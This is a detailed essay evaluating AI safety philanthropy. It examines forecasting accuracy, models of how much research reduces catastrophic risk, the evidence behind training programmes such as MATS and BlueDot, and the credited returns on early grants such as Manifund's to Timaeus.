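We would normally choose between two groups of forecasters by checking which has been more accurate. The 2022 tournament also included questions about nearer events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

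Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress since then. In 2025 the median member of the panel that Murphy and colleagues run gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026.

The specialists' forecasting record does not show that they are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

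Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from past results and find out within a year or two whether they were wrong. When they forecast extinction, they have no trend to extrapolate and no such feedback. They could also predict AI's capabilities correctly and still misjudge whether people will keep control of it. The superforecasters' record on AI progress is relevant to one part of their risk forecast, the pace of that progress, because the expert panel's risk estimate is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate somewhat, though their record doesn't indicate by how much.

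Humanity's survival to 2100 would only slightly favour a lower estimate of extinction risk over a higher one. A forecaster who gave extinction by then a 3% chance would have given survival a 97% chance, while one who gave extinction a 0.38% chance would have given survival 99.62%, which is only about 1.03 times as high.

### A fixed percentage per doubling of effort

The share of the risk that a project removes has far less behind it than the baseline. Hazem's calculator, which estimates the value of one more safety researcher, uses the only framework its author could find. Each doubling of cumulative research effort removes a fixed percentage, s, of the remaining risk:

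Risk after n doublings = baseline × (1 − s)ⁿ

Hazem sets s at 5%. The number comes from a commenter on an earlier online post, who suggested 5% to 10%, and Hazem says that nobody has measured s.

One person contributes a tiny fraction of a doubling. If the field has done Q years of research and a newcomer adds q more, the newcomer contributes log₂(1 + q/Q) doublings, or about 1.44 × q/Q when q is small compared with Q. Hazem's graduate adds 1.7 years to a total of about 15,000, which is 0.00016 of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, that removes about 8 parts in a million of the remaining risk. Hazem then assumes that 70% of this work would have happened anyway, which leaves a reduction of about 2.5 parts in a million.

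With a baseline of 0.75%, the graduate lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 in 100 million. Hazem concludes that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. Hazem later admitted that the baseline should have been 25% but did not update the published results. Because the results are proportional to the baseline, this 33-fold correction would raise the $5.1 million to about $170 million a year without any change in the graduate's work. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead would lower it to about $2.5 million.

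Hazem's result for a lower s is harder to follow, because cutting s from 5% to 3% should reduce the answer by two fifths, to about $3 million a year, but the post gives $1 million.

The doubling rule is attractive because it builds in diminishing returns, and the thousandth researcher probably does add less than the tenth. But its users rarely check what total reduction it implies. Going from one year of research to 15,000 takes almost 14 doublings. If each doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5%, the total reduction is roughly half, and at 10% it is 77%. If the count starts at 100 years of research instead of one, the total reduction at 5% per doubling is only 31%. Nobody knows where the count should start, or whether research has reduced the risk by anything like these amounts.

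People who agree on how much a larger field would reduce risk can still disagree about how much the next researcher would reduce it. Suppose that expanding the field from 1,100 people to 11,000 would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If every newcomer contributes equally, each one lowers the risk by about 10 in a million. If each doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount, the next person lowers it by 39 in a million and the last by 4 in a million. If safety depends on one or two breakthroughs, most newcomers contribute nothing and the risk falls in sudden steps.

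Unlike QARYs, the rule treats a year of research on any topic as equally useful. It also gives no guidance on lobbying for a law, where doubling the number of lobbyists might achieve nothing until the bill passes. Measuring s directly would require comparing the rate of catastrophe under different amounts of research, but we can observe only one world.

### Rethink Priorities' simulation

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities built a more elaborate model to compare work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range of possible values for each input, with probabilities attached, instead of a single number. The software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it picks a value for each input at random, calculates a result, and repeats this 150,000 times. This produces a spread of results as well as an average.

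In each run, the software also randomly selects whether the project makes no difference, lowers the risk, or backfires. Even a project that lowers the risk has value only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. If no catastrophe was coming, or one occurs anyway, the run scores zero.

Under the default settings, any single project will probably have no effect. In a comment on Hazem's post, Mo Putera lists the defaults for a small project on AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. For a much larger project, the chance of no effect is 97.3% and the other settings are the same. Rethink Priorities chose defaults it considered reasonable, and users can change all of them.

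Out of 1,000 small projects with these settings, 964 have no effect on the risk, about 25 lower it and about 11 raise it. The harm from the 11 cancels the benefit of about three successes, so the average project lowers the risk by roughly 2.2% as much as a successful one.

Modelers then multiply this small reduction in risk by the value of what is saved, which is potentially enormous. Hazem counts about 90 billion people by including future generations and discounting them for the chance that something else kills them first. Rethink Priorities stops counting after a thousand years by default, but users can extend the period. Over a long enough future, descendants who spread through space would vastly outnumber everyone alive today. The estimate then depends mostly on how long they last and how fast they spread, and there is essentially no evidence about either. Whether a funder should act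 on a tiny chance of so large a benefit is a separate question, about decision rules.

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average result of a 150,000-run simulation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a project has a 2 in 1 million chance of preventing extinction, which would gain a billion units, and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing it, which would lose a billion. The true average is 1,000 units, but 150,000 runs are too few to estimate it reliably, because they would contain an average of only 0.3 rescues and 0.15 disasters. About 64% of simulations would contain neither and have an average of zero. A simulation with a single rescue would have an average of about +6,700, and one with a single disaster about −6,700.

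In this simple case, about 300 million runs would reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true average. Rethink Priorities needed billions because the size of the benefit in its model also varies enormously between runs. The average eventually converges, so the expected value can be estimated despite the swings. The swings do mean that a few rare runs determine the expected value, and that nobody can predict what a particular project will achieve.

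Rethink Priorities could have removed much of the noise by multiplying each result by its probability instead of picking outcomes at random. It chose random outcomes because a probability-weighted average does not show how often a donor's money achieves nothing, which matters to anyone averse to risk. Removing the noise would not make the estimate more trustworthy, because a model with the wrong inputs will converge on the wrong number however many times it is run.

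### When a project might make things worse

Whether such a project is worth funding at all depends on its chance of doing harm. Let g be the probability that an effect is good, given that there is one, and let b be the size of a backfire relative to a success. The expected effect, given that there is one, is:

g − (1 − g) × b

This is positive only when g is greater than b ÷ (1 + b).

| Size of a backfire relative to a success | Chance of a good effect needed to break even |
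|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

At the default settings, if an intervention has any effect, the chance that the effect is good is 70%, well above the 23% needed for the expected effect to be positive. A backfire would have to be more than 2.3 times as large as a success to make the expected effect negative. This threshold doesn't depend on the chance of no effect, so raising that chance from 96% to 99.9% would shrink the expected benefit but not turn it into a harm.

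Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that safety research raises catastrophe risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. This would cut the estimated benefit by only a fifth.

But b is the average size of a backfire, so a few very large backfires can make it high even when most are small. If nine backfires in ten are 30% as large as a success and the tenth is 25 times as large, b is 2.8. The break-even chance of success then rises to 73%, above the default of 70%. A safety project that accidentally helped a careless company build powerful AI sooner could be one of these very large backfires. Open Philanthropy's disputed grant to OpenAI may or may not be another.

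Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will kill everyone, disputes the idea that most projects have no effect. In a reply to Hazem, he argued that worthless work does harm by taking up attention, and that it is very hard for a project to end up neutral. The average project in the default model is worth 2.2% of a success. If each of the 964 projects that the model assumes do nothing instead did harm equal to 2.3% of a success, the whole programme would have a negative expected value.

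None of this determines g, and the 70% is a judgement. Michael Dickens, who re-ranked the YouTube channels, told Hazem that adjusting the model is the wrong place to begin. Dickens thinks nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it. Such a theory would at least give funders a reason to assign different projects different chances of helping. Under a single default, a test for dangerous behaviour and a method that makes AI easier to sell count as equally likely to help.

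### Explicit guesses and false precision

The best defence of these models is that funders have to guess anyway. The organiser of the researcher survey argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy decision is implicitly a bet on the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. Writing a guess down also lets other people criticise it. A member of the forecasting group that Hazem had misquoted noticed the 33-fold error because Hazem had given the number and its supposed source. Nobody could have caught the error if Hazem had written only that the risk was low but worth taking seriously.

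Rethink Priorities says that building its model forced its researchers to clarify their assumptions and showed them which inputs drove the results. The researchers consider the model inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes and want users to weigh its results alongside other evidence.

Critics worry that the numbers will look more reliable than they are. Readers may take a figure of $5.1 million a year to mean that the true answer is near $5 million, but a single correction moves it to $170 million. Replacing each number with a range only partly helps. As Rethink Priorities acknowledges, someone ignorant about a quantity has no good way to choose the ends of its range, and much of the expected value comes from those extremes. The ranges also don't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong, so the results look more certain than they should.

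The assumption of independence is a more technical problem and could be more serious. Rethink Priorities draws most inputs separately, so a high value for one says nothing about the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 100, that a good effect has an average probability of 70%, and that a backfire is as large as a success. If these are independent, a project that has an effect is worth 0.4 × 50.5, or about +20 units. Now suppose the chance of a good effect is 95% when the future is small and 45% when it is large. The average is still 70%, but the expected value is:

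½ × (0.90 × 1) + ½ × (−0.10 × 100) = −4.55

Powerful AI might make the future larger and also make well-meant interference more dangerous, which would link the two. Rethink Priorities gives a similar example, in which projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, and says the expected value could then be massively negative. It also says that, without a specific link to model, assuming independence may be the best option available. That is a reasonable starting point, but even the sign of the result can then depend on a relationship nobody has studied.

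Rethink Priorities has since started a fund that spreads donations over several causes. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* says one reason for this approach is that its models are "inevitably imperfect". A donor who followed the expected values literally would give everything to the cause with the highest one, and whether that was the long-term future could depend on which 150,000 runs the computer happened to draw.

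## Surveys and comparison groups in AI safety training programmes

Nobody can yet check whether a grant has made an AI catastrophe less likely. Checking whether someone who finished a training programme now works in AI safety is much easier, because the answer is available within two years and usually appears on the person's LinkedIn page. Evaluators should therefore test this link of the causal chain at least as well as any other.

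In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, ranging from introductory courses to full-time research fellowships. The auditor used AI to search each programme's public material for claims about results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
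| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The audit covers only what programmes publish, so a zero doesn't rule out private studies, but it does leave donors with little evidence for checking a programme's claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates move into impactful roles within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes this claim only in recruitment posts. Kairos, another training organisation, raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

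The auditor also thought that the better-funded programmes were less rigorous, but the evidence for this is weak. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd, a leader of the research fellowship MATS, suggested that it did so because it was struggling to raise money. He added that MATS has the most money of the 17 and shares a lot of data, and the auditor agreed that MATS was among the most transparent.

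Most surprisingly, none of the programmes has a comparison group. According to the auditor, every programme rejects a large majority of its applicants, scores them numerically and keeps their contact details, so each already has a list of similar people who didn't take part.

### What alumni say about their own careers

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), 49% in a job and 29% independently. The share among all alumni of the four programmes could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to answer, so the true share is probably below 78%.

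One of the 72 respondents to the MATS alumni survey (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. In a correction to the survey report, MATS disclosed that two more alumni who did such work had answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Adding them would have raised the share to about 4%.

MATS also asked how the programme had affected alumni's publications, the most common of which was a post on the online forum LessWrong. In response, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure pools the two answers, so if "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" means 70%, the share of publications attributable to MATS could be anywhere from 16% to 55%, depending on how many people chose each word. Alumni also can't observe the career they would have had without the programme, so their answers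 would be guesses even if they gave exact probabilities.

The most debated result is that 30% of alumni would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS may be reporting its selection of motivated people as an effect of the programme. That is plausible, but people will also work unpaid for something they expect to help them a great deal, so the 30% is about as consistent with a programme that changes careers as with one that doesn't.

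Later surveys have similar weaknesses. MATS surveyed and interviewed people roughly five months after an extension of its programme in spring 2024, but only 18 responded. Its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 got 123 replies, but MATS's analysts describe the survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treat its results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

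The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp used a cost of about $30,000 per new researcher. The assessors warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so participants who seem to have moved into research through the camp might have done so without it. If half of the new researchers would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional researcher doubles to $60,000. One assessor also converted the result into QARYs, the Center for AI Safety's research-year unit, and got 333 per $1 million. The assessor lowered this to about 75 after a reader pointed out that the unit applies a 20% annual discount and gives engineers a low weight.

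BlueDot estimated that, of the 105 people from its 2022 course who were working on AI safety by 2024, 20 would not be doing so if they had not taken it. It compared their career plans in 2022 with their survey answers two years later. BlueDot was still assessing its own course, but its estimate is less than a fifth of the number a simple count would give.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Coefficient Giving staff explain that in 2020 and 2023 they asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers, partly to evaluate the funder's own grants. More than 60% of respondents named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important factors, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. This is reasonable evidence that such projects matter to the people who end up in the field. But the surveys mostly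 missed people who took the same courses and then left, and a respondent who credits one course might otherwise have taken another a few months later.

### Who would have got the job otherwise?

A placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Suppose 40 of a hypothetical programme's 60 fellows get jobs in AI safety. If 30% of those 40 would not have done so otherwise, the programme brought 12 people into the field. If equally good candidates would have filled half of those 12 posts, the programme added six researchers, although its placement rate is 67%.

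Alumni surveys address only the first condition, so evaluators have to ask employers about the second. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations are extremely selective because they lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. The supply of junior researchers is growing quickly. Weronika Żurek's review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the number of posts depends on the number of supervisors, training another junior researcher mostly adds to the competition for the same posts.

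Alumni's accounts of what helped them are consistent with this. In the 2025 survey, better research or technical skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference had 75 mentions combined. Those three help someone win a post against other candidates, whereas skill can also improve their work.

The programmes still save hiring managers time by selecting and testing people, and some alumni found organisations that create new posts. The auditor suggested asking each hiring manager, at the time of hiring, who else was in the final group and what the manager would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours came closest to this when it reported 15 headhunting cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

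### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

Comparing everyone a programme admits with everyone it rejects would flatter the programme, because the admitted applicants were stronger to begin with. The auditor proposed a standard method called regression discontinuity, which concentrates on applicants close to the cutoff, where a slightly different reviewer could have reversed the decision. For a fellowship it would work like this:

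1. The evaluator fixes the outcome in advance, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. The programme supplies its old application scores, and the evaluator looks up what applicants near the cutoff are doing now, both admitted and rejected.
3. The evaluator plots the share in AI safety jobs against the application score, and fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it.
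4. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect of being offered a place.

Stronger applicants tend to do better with or without a fellowship, and the slopes of the lines fitted to outcomes on either side of the admissions cutoff account for this. Only the chance of getting a place should change abruptly at the cutoff, so a jump in outcomes there is good evidence that the programme made a difference.

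Suppose the cutoff is 70 out of 100, and the lines reach it at 45% from below and 60% from above, a jump of 15 percentage points. Some admitted applicants will have declined their place, and some rejected ones will have got in a year later. If 90% of those just above the cutoff eventually took part and 15% of those just below did, an offer raised participation by only 75 percentage points. The effect of taking part is then 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 percentage points.

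This adjustment would matter at MATS. Its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship. The comparison then measures what MATS adds over the next best programme, which is usually less than what it adds over no programme.

Economists already use the method to study grants for young researchers. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch discussion paper, applies it to the Rubicon grant, which pays for up to two years abroad at the start of an academic career. A committee had ranked the proposals, so the economists could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and follow both groups through a database of publications.

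The method depends on near-ties being close to random, and there is some evidence that they are in AI safety. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Because only admitted fellows have ratings, these figures understate how well the data separate strong applicants from weak ones across the whole pool. They do suggest that the data are of little use for separating two applicants near the admission cutoff.

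MATS's selection process would still make the analysis awkward. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants reached the final stage, where each research stream ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The cutoff for reaching the final stage is sharp, but it doesn't help an evaluator because applicants who barely cleared it almost never got an offer. The evaluator would need to compare the last person on each stream's list to get an offer with the first to miss out, then combine dozens of these small comparisons. Any mentor who chose people out of order for unrecorded reasons would make one of them unreliable. American biomedical training grants have a similar problem because programme staff can depart from the reviewers' scores.

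Even a large jump would not settle the question about employers. If 100 admitted applicants and 100 near misses compete for the same 100 posts, each group might get 50 without the programme. With it, the admitted group might get 60 and the near misses 40. The evaluator would see a 20-point jump, although the field would still have hired only 100 people.

### How many applicants a study needs

For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual formula is:

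People per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who end up in AI safety jobs. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 94 people per group, while a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 384, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

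Regression discontinuity needs more people than this because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a high score, and applicants with high scores are nearly always the ones admitted. If applicants are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs four times as many, or about 376 and 1,500 per group.

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, the bootcamp ARENA takes about 30, and MATS now takes a little over 100. Only some of these participants are near the admission cutoff. With 15 people on each side of the cutoff in each cohort, even the simple comparison needs seven cohorts to detect the larger rise and 26 to detect the smaller one. In a single cohort, nine of the 15 admitted applicants and six of the 15 near misses might end up in AI safety jobs. The 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −15 to +55 percentage points, so the result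 would not be evidence that the programme had failed or that it had succeeded.

The auditor therefore favours pooling applicants across programmes. If one in ten of the fellows finishing in 2026 narrowly made a cutoff, and as many applicants narrowly missed one, a pooled study would have at least 200 people in each group from that year alone. A simple comparison of groups that size could detect a 20-point rise, but not a 10-point one. The drawback of pooling is that good results from one programme could mask bad results from another.

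A programme that studies its past applicants needs their consent or another documented legal basis before it uses their scores for research, because they gave their details for a selection decision. One critic of retrospective studies pointed out that a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was good. Publicly registering the outcomes and planned analysis beforehand would make that harder. It would also help if the person coding each applicant's career didn't know who had been admitted.

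### Speed, star fellows and mentors' time

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists chiefly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and only secondarily to recruit people who would not otherwise have entered the field. This aim is sensible if time is short. Getting a researcher started six months earlier adds 2.5% as much work as recruiting a new one if researchers have 20 useful years ahead, but 12.5% if they have only four.

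How much a programme speeds up careers is at least as easy to measure as whether it brings people into the field. An evaluator could compare how many months admitted applicants and those narrowly rejected took to find their first AI safety job. So far the evidence comes from a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, in which 14% said the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months and 10% said by more than six.

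The objection I find hardest to answer came from someone who has assessed hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps.

 

In that assessor's experience, the best three participants out of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and the bootcamp exists mainly for them. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth does not show how the bootcamp affects those three. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme, so it may make the most difference near the cutoff. Neither has data on this. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know the effect at the cutoff, but deciding whether the programme should exist also requires knowing its effect on the best participants.

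If programmes can't identify future stars in advance, some will be near the admission cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. A senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues give this some support, since the two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". However, the ML4Good assessor could not recall anyone who was admitted from the bottom tenth and finished in the top tenth. The study would also have to be very large. If a fellowship raised the share of people who go on to found a research organisation from 0.5% to 2%, detecting the change would take roughly 860 people per group.

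When successes are this rare, evaluators have to look at individual histories. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. The founder of another organisation, Timaeus, thought something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

A commenter with a background in global health wanted MATS to go further and, for one intake, randomise admission among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors will work only with the strongest candidates. Kidd expected AI to match human abilities within a few years, and argued that weaker fellows would waste mentors' time in that period and that the results would take another 6 to 18 months to arrive. There was also disagreement about whether it would be fair for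 the top-ranked applicant to lose a place by chance.

These are good reasons not to randomise a whole intake, but they matter much less for a lottery between two applicants whom a mentor considers equally good. Such trials are feasible elsewhere. A programme that helps students move to Germany is running one on its applicants, and researchers have interviewed 81% of the first three cohorts. Urgency also doesn't justify skipping the retrospective comparison, which takes none of the mentors' time and doesn't affect who gets a place.

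Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS and never published them. Its staff may well judge safety research better than a general evaluator could, which matters because counts of jobs and papers don't measure the quality of the research. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, but thought few people could staff one. However, finding out whether narrowly rejected applicants also got jobs doesn't take rare expertise. Other donors can't use an unpublished evaluation, and outsiders can't check it for mistakes, whereas readers quickly found mistakes in the published estimates for YouTube channels and safety careers.

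### Work since the audit

ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who did not reply, the full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before it surveyed alumni. It has no comparison group yet but aims to include one for its next cohort. It usually interviews about 40 applicants for 20 places, so each bootcamp could supply a comparison group of about 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place. Five bootcamps would be enough to detect a rise in an outcome from 40% to 60% with a simple comparison.

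MATS is working on an updated impact analysis, and Kairos is building a database in which participants and job applicants can agree to share their information. The auditor has offered to help design a pooled study and is considering a separate study of how long employers' vacancies stay open and why their searches fail.

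## Case histories of grants and research programmes

Some funders expect a small number of grants to do most of the good. In 2016 Open Philanthropy called this hits-based giving. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes could make up for many failures. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, describes a less extreme distribution, in which it expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

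If one grant in ten succeeds and the others achieve nothing, each success must be worth at least ten times the cost of an average grant to justify the programme. Identifying a bad funder from its results takes many grants, since even a good funder with that success rate has a 12% chance of no successes in 20 grants. Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) proposed a study to count the successes. A similar count for AI safety would first require a definition of success.

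Manifund, a platform that gives experts budgets to donate as they choose, published a list of its best AI safety grants while raising money for its 2026 programme. It argued that under a hits-based approach, a few big successes are enough to show that the programme works. To help choose the grants, its staff had Claude rank past ones in hindsight, and they included six of the top eight. One grant of $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

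Manifund is right that one success can justify a whole programme, but to tell whether it did, we need to know what the success was worth and how much of it the funder caused. A list of successes doesn't include either number, and it can't be used to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose 2% of new projects succeed regardless of who funds them. A funder who picks 100 at random then has an 87% chance of backing at least one success. The list would also leave out any grant that did harm. Manifund has a public dashboard of its grants, so an outsider could assess the failures too.

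Reporting on every grant removes the bias from picking winners, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers whole cohorts of a blogger's grants programme, including grantees who never replied and a researcher who found the project too hard and returned the money. One grant supported a ballot proposal for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council, perhaps to block any reform, put a rival system on the ballot, and it passed. The blogger couldn't say whether the grant had succeeded.

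### The first grant to Timaeus

Manifund's best case is Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In August 2023 four of Manifund's experts gave its founders $143,000 for a planned six-month project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that also drew researchers from AISI. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the funder's largest for AI safety so far.

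Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant like a startup investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants.

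Small changes to the assumptions are enough to reverse that last comparison.

| Assumption changed | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Only the unconditional part of the $160 million counts | 36-fold | $5.15 million |
| Donors in each later year take a fifth of the "shares" | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
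| The return is scaled down for the growth in Coefficient Giving's spending since 2024 | 9-fold | $1.3 million |

The third row reflects the terms of the grant, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The fourth row applies the dilution that early investors in a real startup face whenever the company sells new shares. For the last row, Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it spent $168 million on technical safety, security and training in 2024 and expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Grants have grown across the field for reasons unrelated to Timaeus.

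Nobody can say how the credit should be divided. Resolution names seven founders, four of whom came from Timaeus, but Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist.

The history confirms that money paid for researchers, that they published papers, and that the organisation survived and attracted more money. These are only the early links of the causal chain, and the history doesn't confirm that anyone is safer. A large grant from Coefficient Giving shows that its staff think highly of the team, but this is another expert judgement, not a measurement of risk. Resolution's founders write that all their research bets could fail, and that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the most advanced models. At its launch, Timaeus warned that its research might speed up AI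 capabilities, so even the direction of the final effect is uncertain.

### Looking for traces

An evaluator with only one case can't compare groups, but can use process tracing. This means working out what traces a claimed cause would have left, and then checking whether they exist. How much a trace should change the evaluator's mind depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false:

Odds after = odds before × P(trace | claim true) ÷ P(trace | claim false)

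In a hoop test, researchers look for a trace that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true. If they don't find it, they can reject the claim, but finding it proves little. A "smoking gun" is a trace that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, so finding one nearly proves the claim. Not finding one is only weak evidence against it.

Manifund claims that its grant let Timaeus start months earlier. The grant did arrive before other research funding, as that claim requires. Timaeus's founders had begun planning in June 2023, two months before the grant, so Manifund can't have given them the idea, but it could still have helped them start sooner.

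The claim that Manifund's grant helped Timaeus win money from SFF rests mostly on testimony. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, quotes Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, who is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role. But a grateful founder might well say this even if the grant hadn't affected SFF's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start with a 30% chance that it did. If Hoogland's statement is 90% likely when the claim is true and 60% likely when it is false, the chance rises only to 39%. Suppose instead that SFF's notes from 2023 show that a reviewer ignored Timaeus until Manifund's experts backed it. If such a note is 40% likely when the claim is true and 2% likely when it is false, the chance rises from 30% to 90%. An evaluator should therefore ask SFF for its notes before interviewing more founders.

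Richardson, who works for Manifund, concedes that Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway. This is more informative than praise because Manifund had an incentive to leave it out. It also undermines the 53-fold return. If Timaeus had an 80% chance of reaching the same point without the grant, then in expectation Manifund caused only a fifth of the $7.6 million, or about $1.5 million, plus the value of the months it saved.

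If Timaeus had reduced the risk from AI, there should be evidence of it at the companies that build AI. A developer might have changed its training methods because of Timaeus's research, or delayed a release after using its tools. Richardson reports talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, but those talks would be likely whether or not the research changed anything there.

### Informal judgement and its critics

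In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that had just run out of money, accused the largest AI safety funders of judging grants informally. Open Philanthropy had rejected the group by email, citing its limited counterfactual impact and doubts about its political skills, but had given no scores or benchmarks. The critic had previously run grant rounds for homelessness services, in which a housing programme could earn up to eight points for supplying as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. As a rejected applicant, the critic isn't neutral, but the emails the critic published are as vague as described.

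One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small AI safety projects, replied to a critic that estimating cost-effectiveness correctly is so difficult that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative best guesses. Another doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and the critic gave examples from other foundations. A third objection was that applicants would game fixed targets, for instance by booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well.

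I think the critic is right that written criteria would help applicants and show a funder's priorities. Open Philanthropy did publish a list of considerations, but it weighed them "holistically", so applicants couldn't tell which had counted against them. The comparison with housing is weaker, because a flat is close to what a homelessness funder wants, whereas a meeting with a congressional aide is many uncertain steps from preventing a catastrophe.

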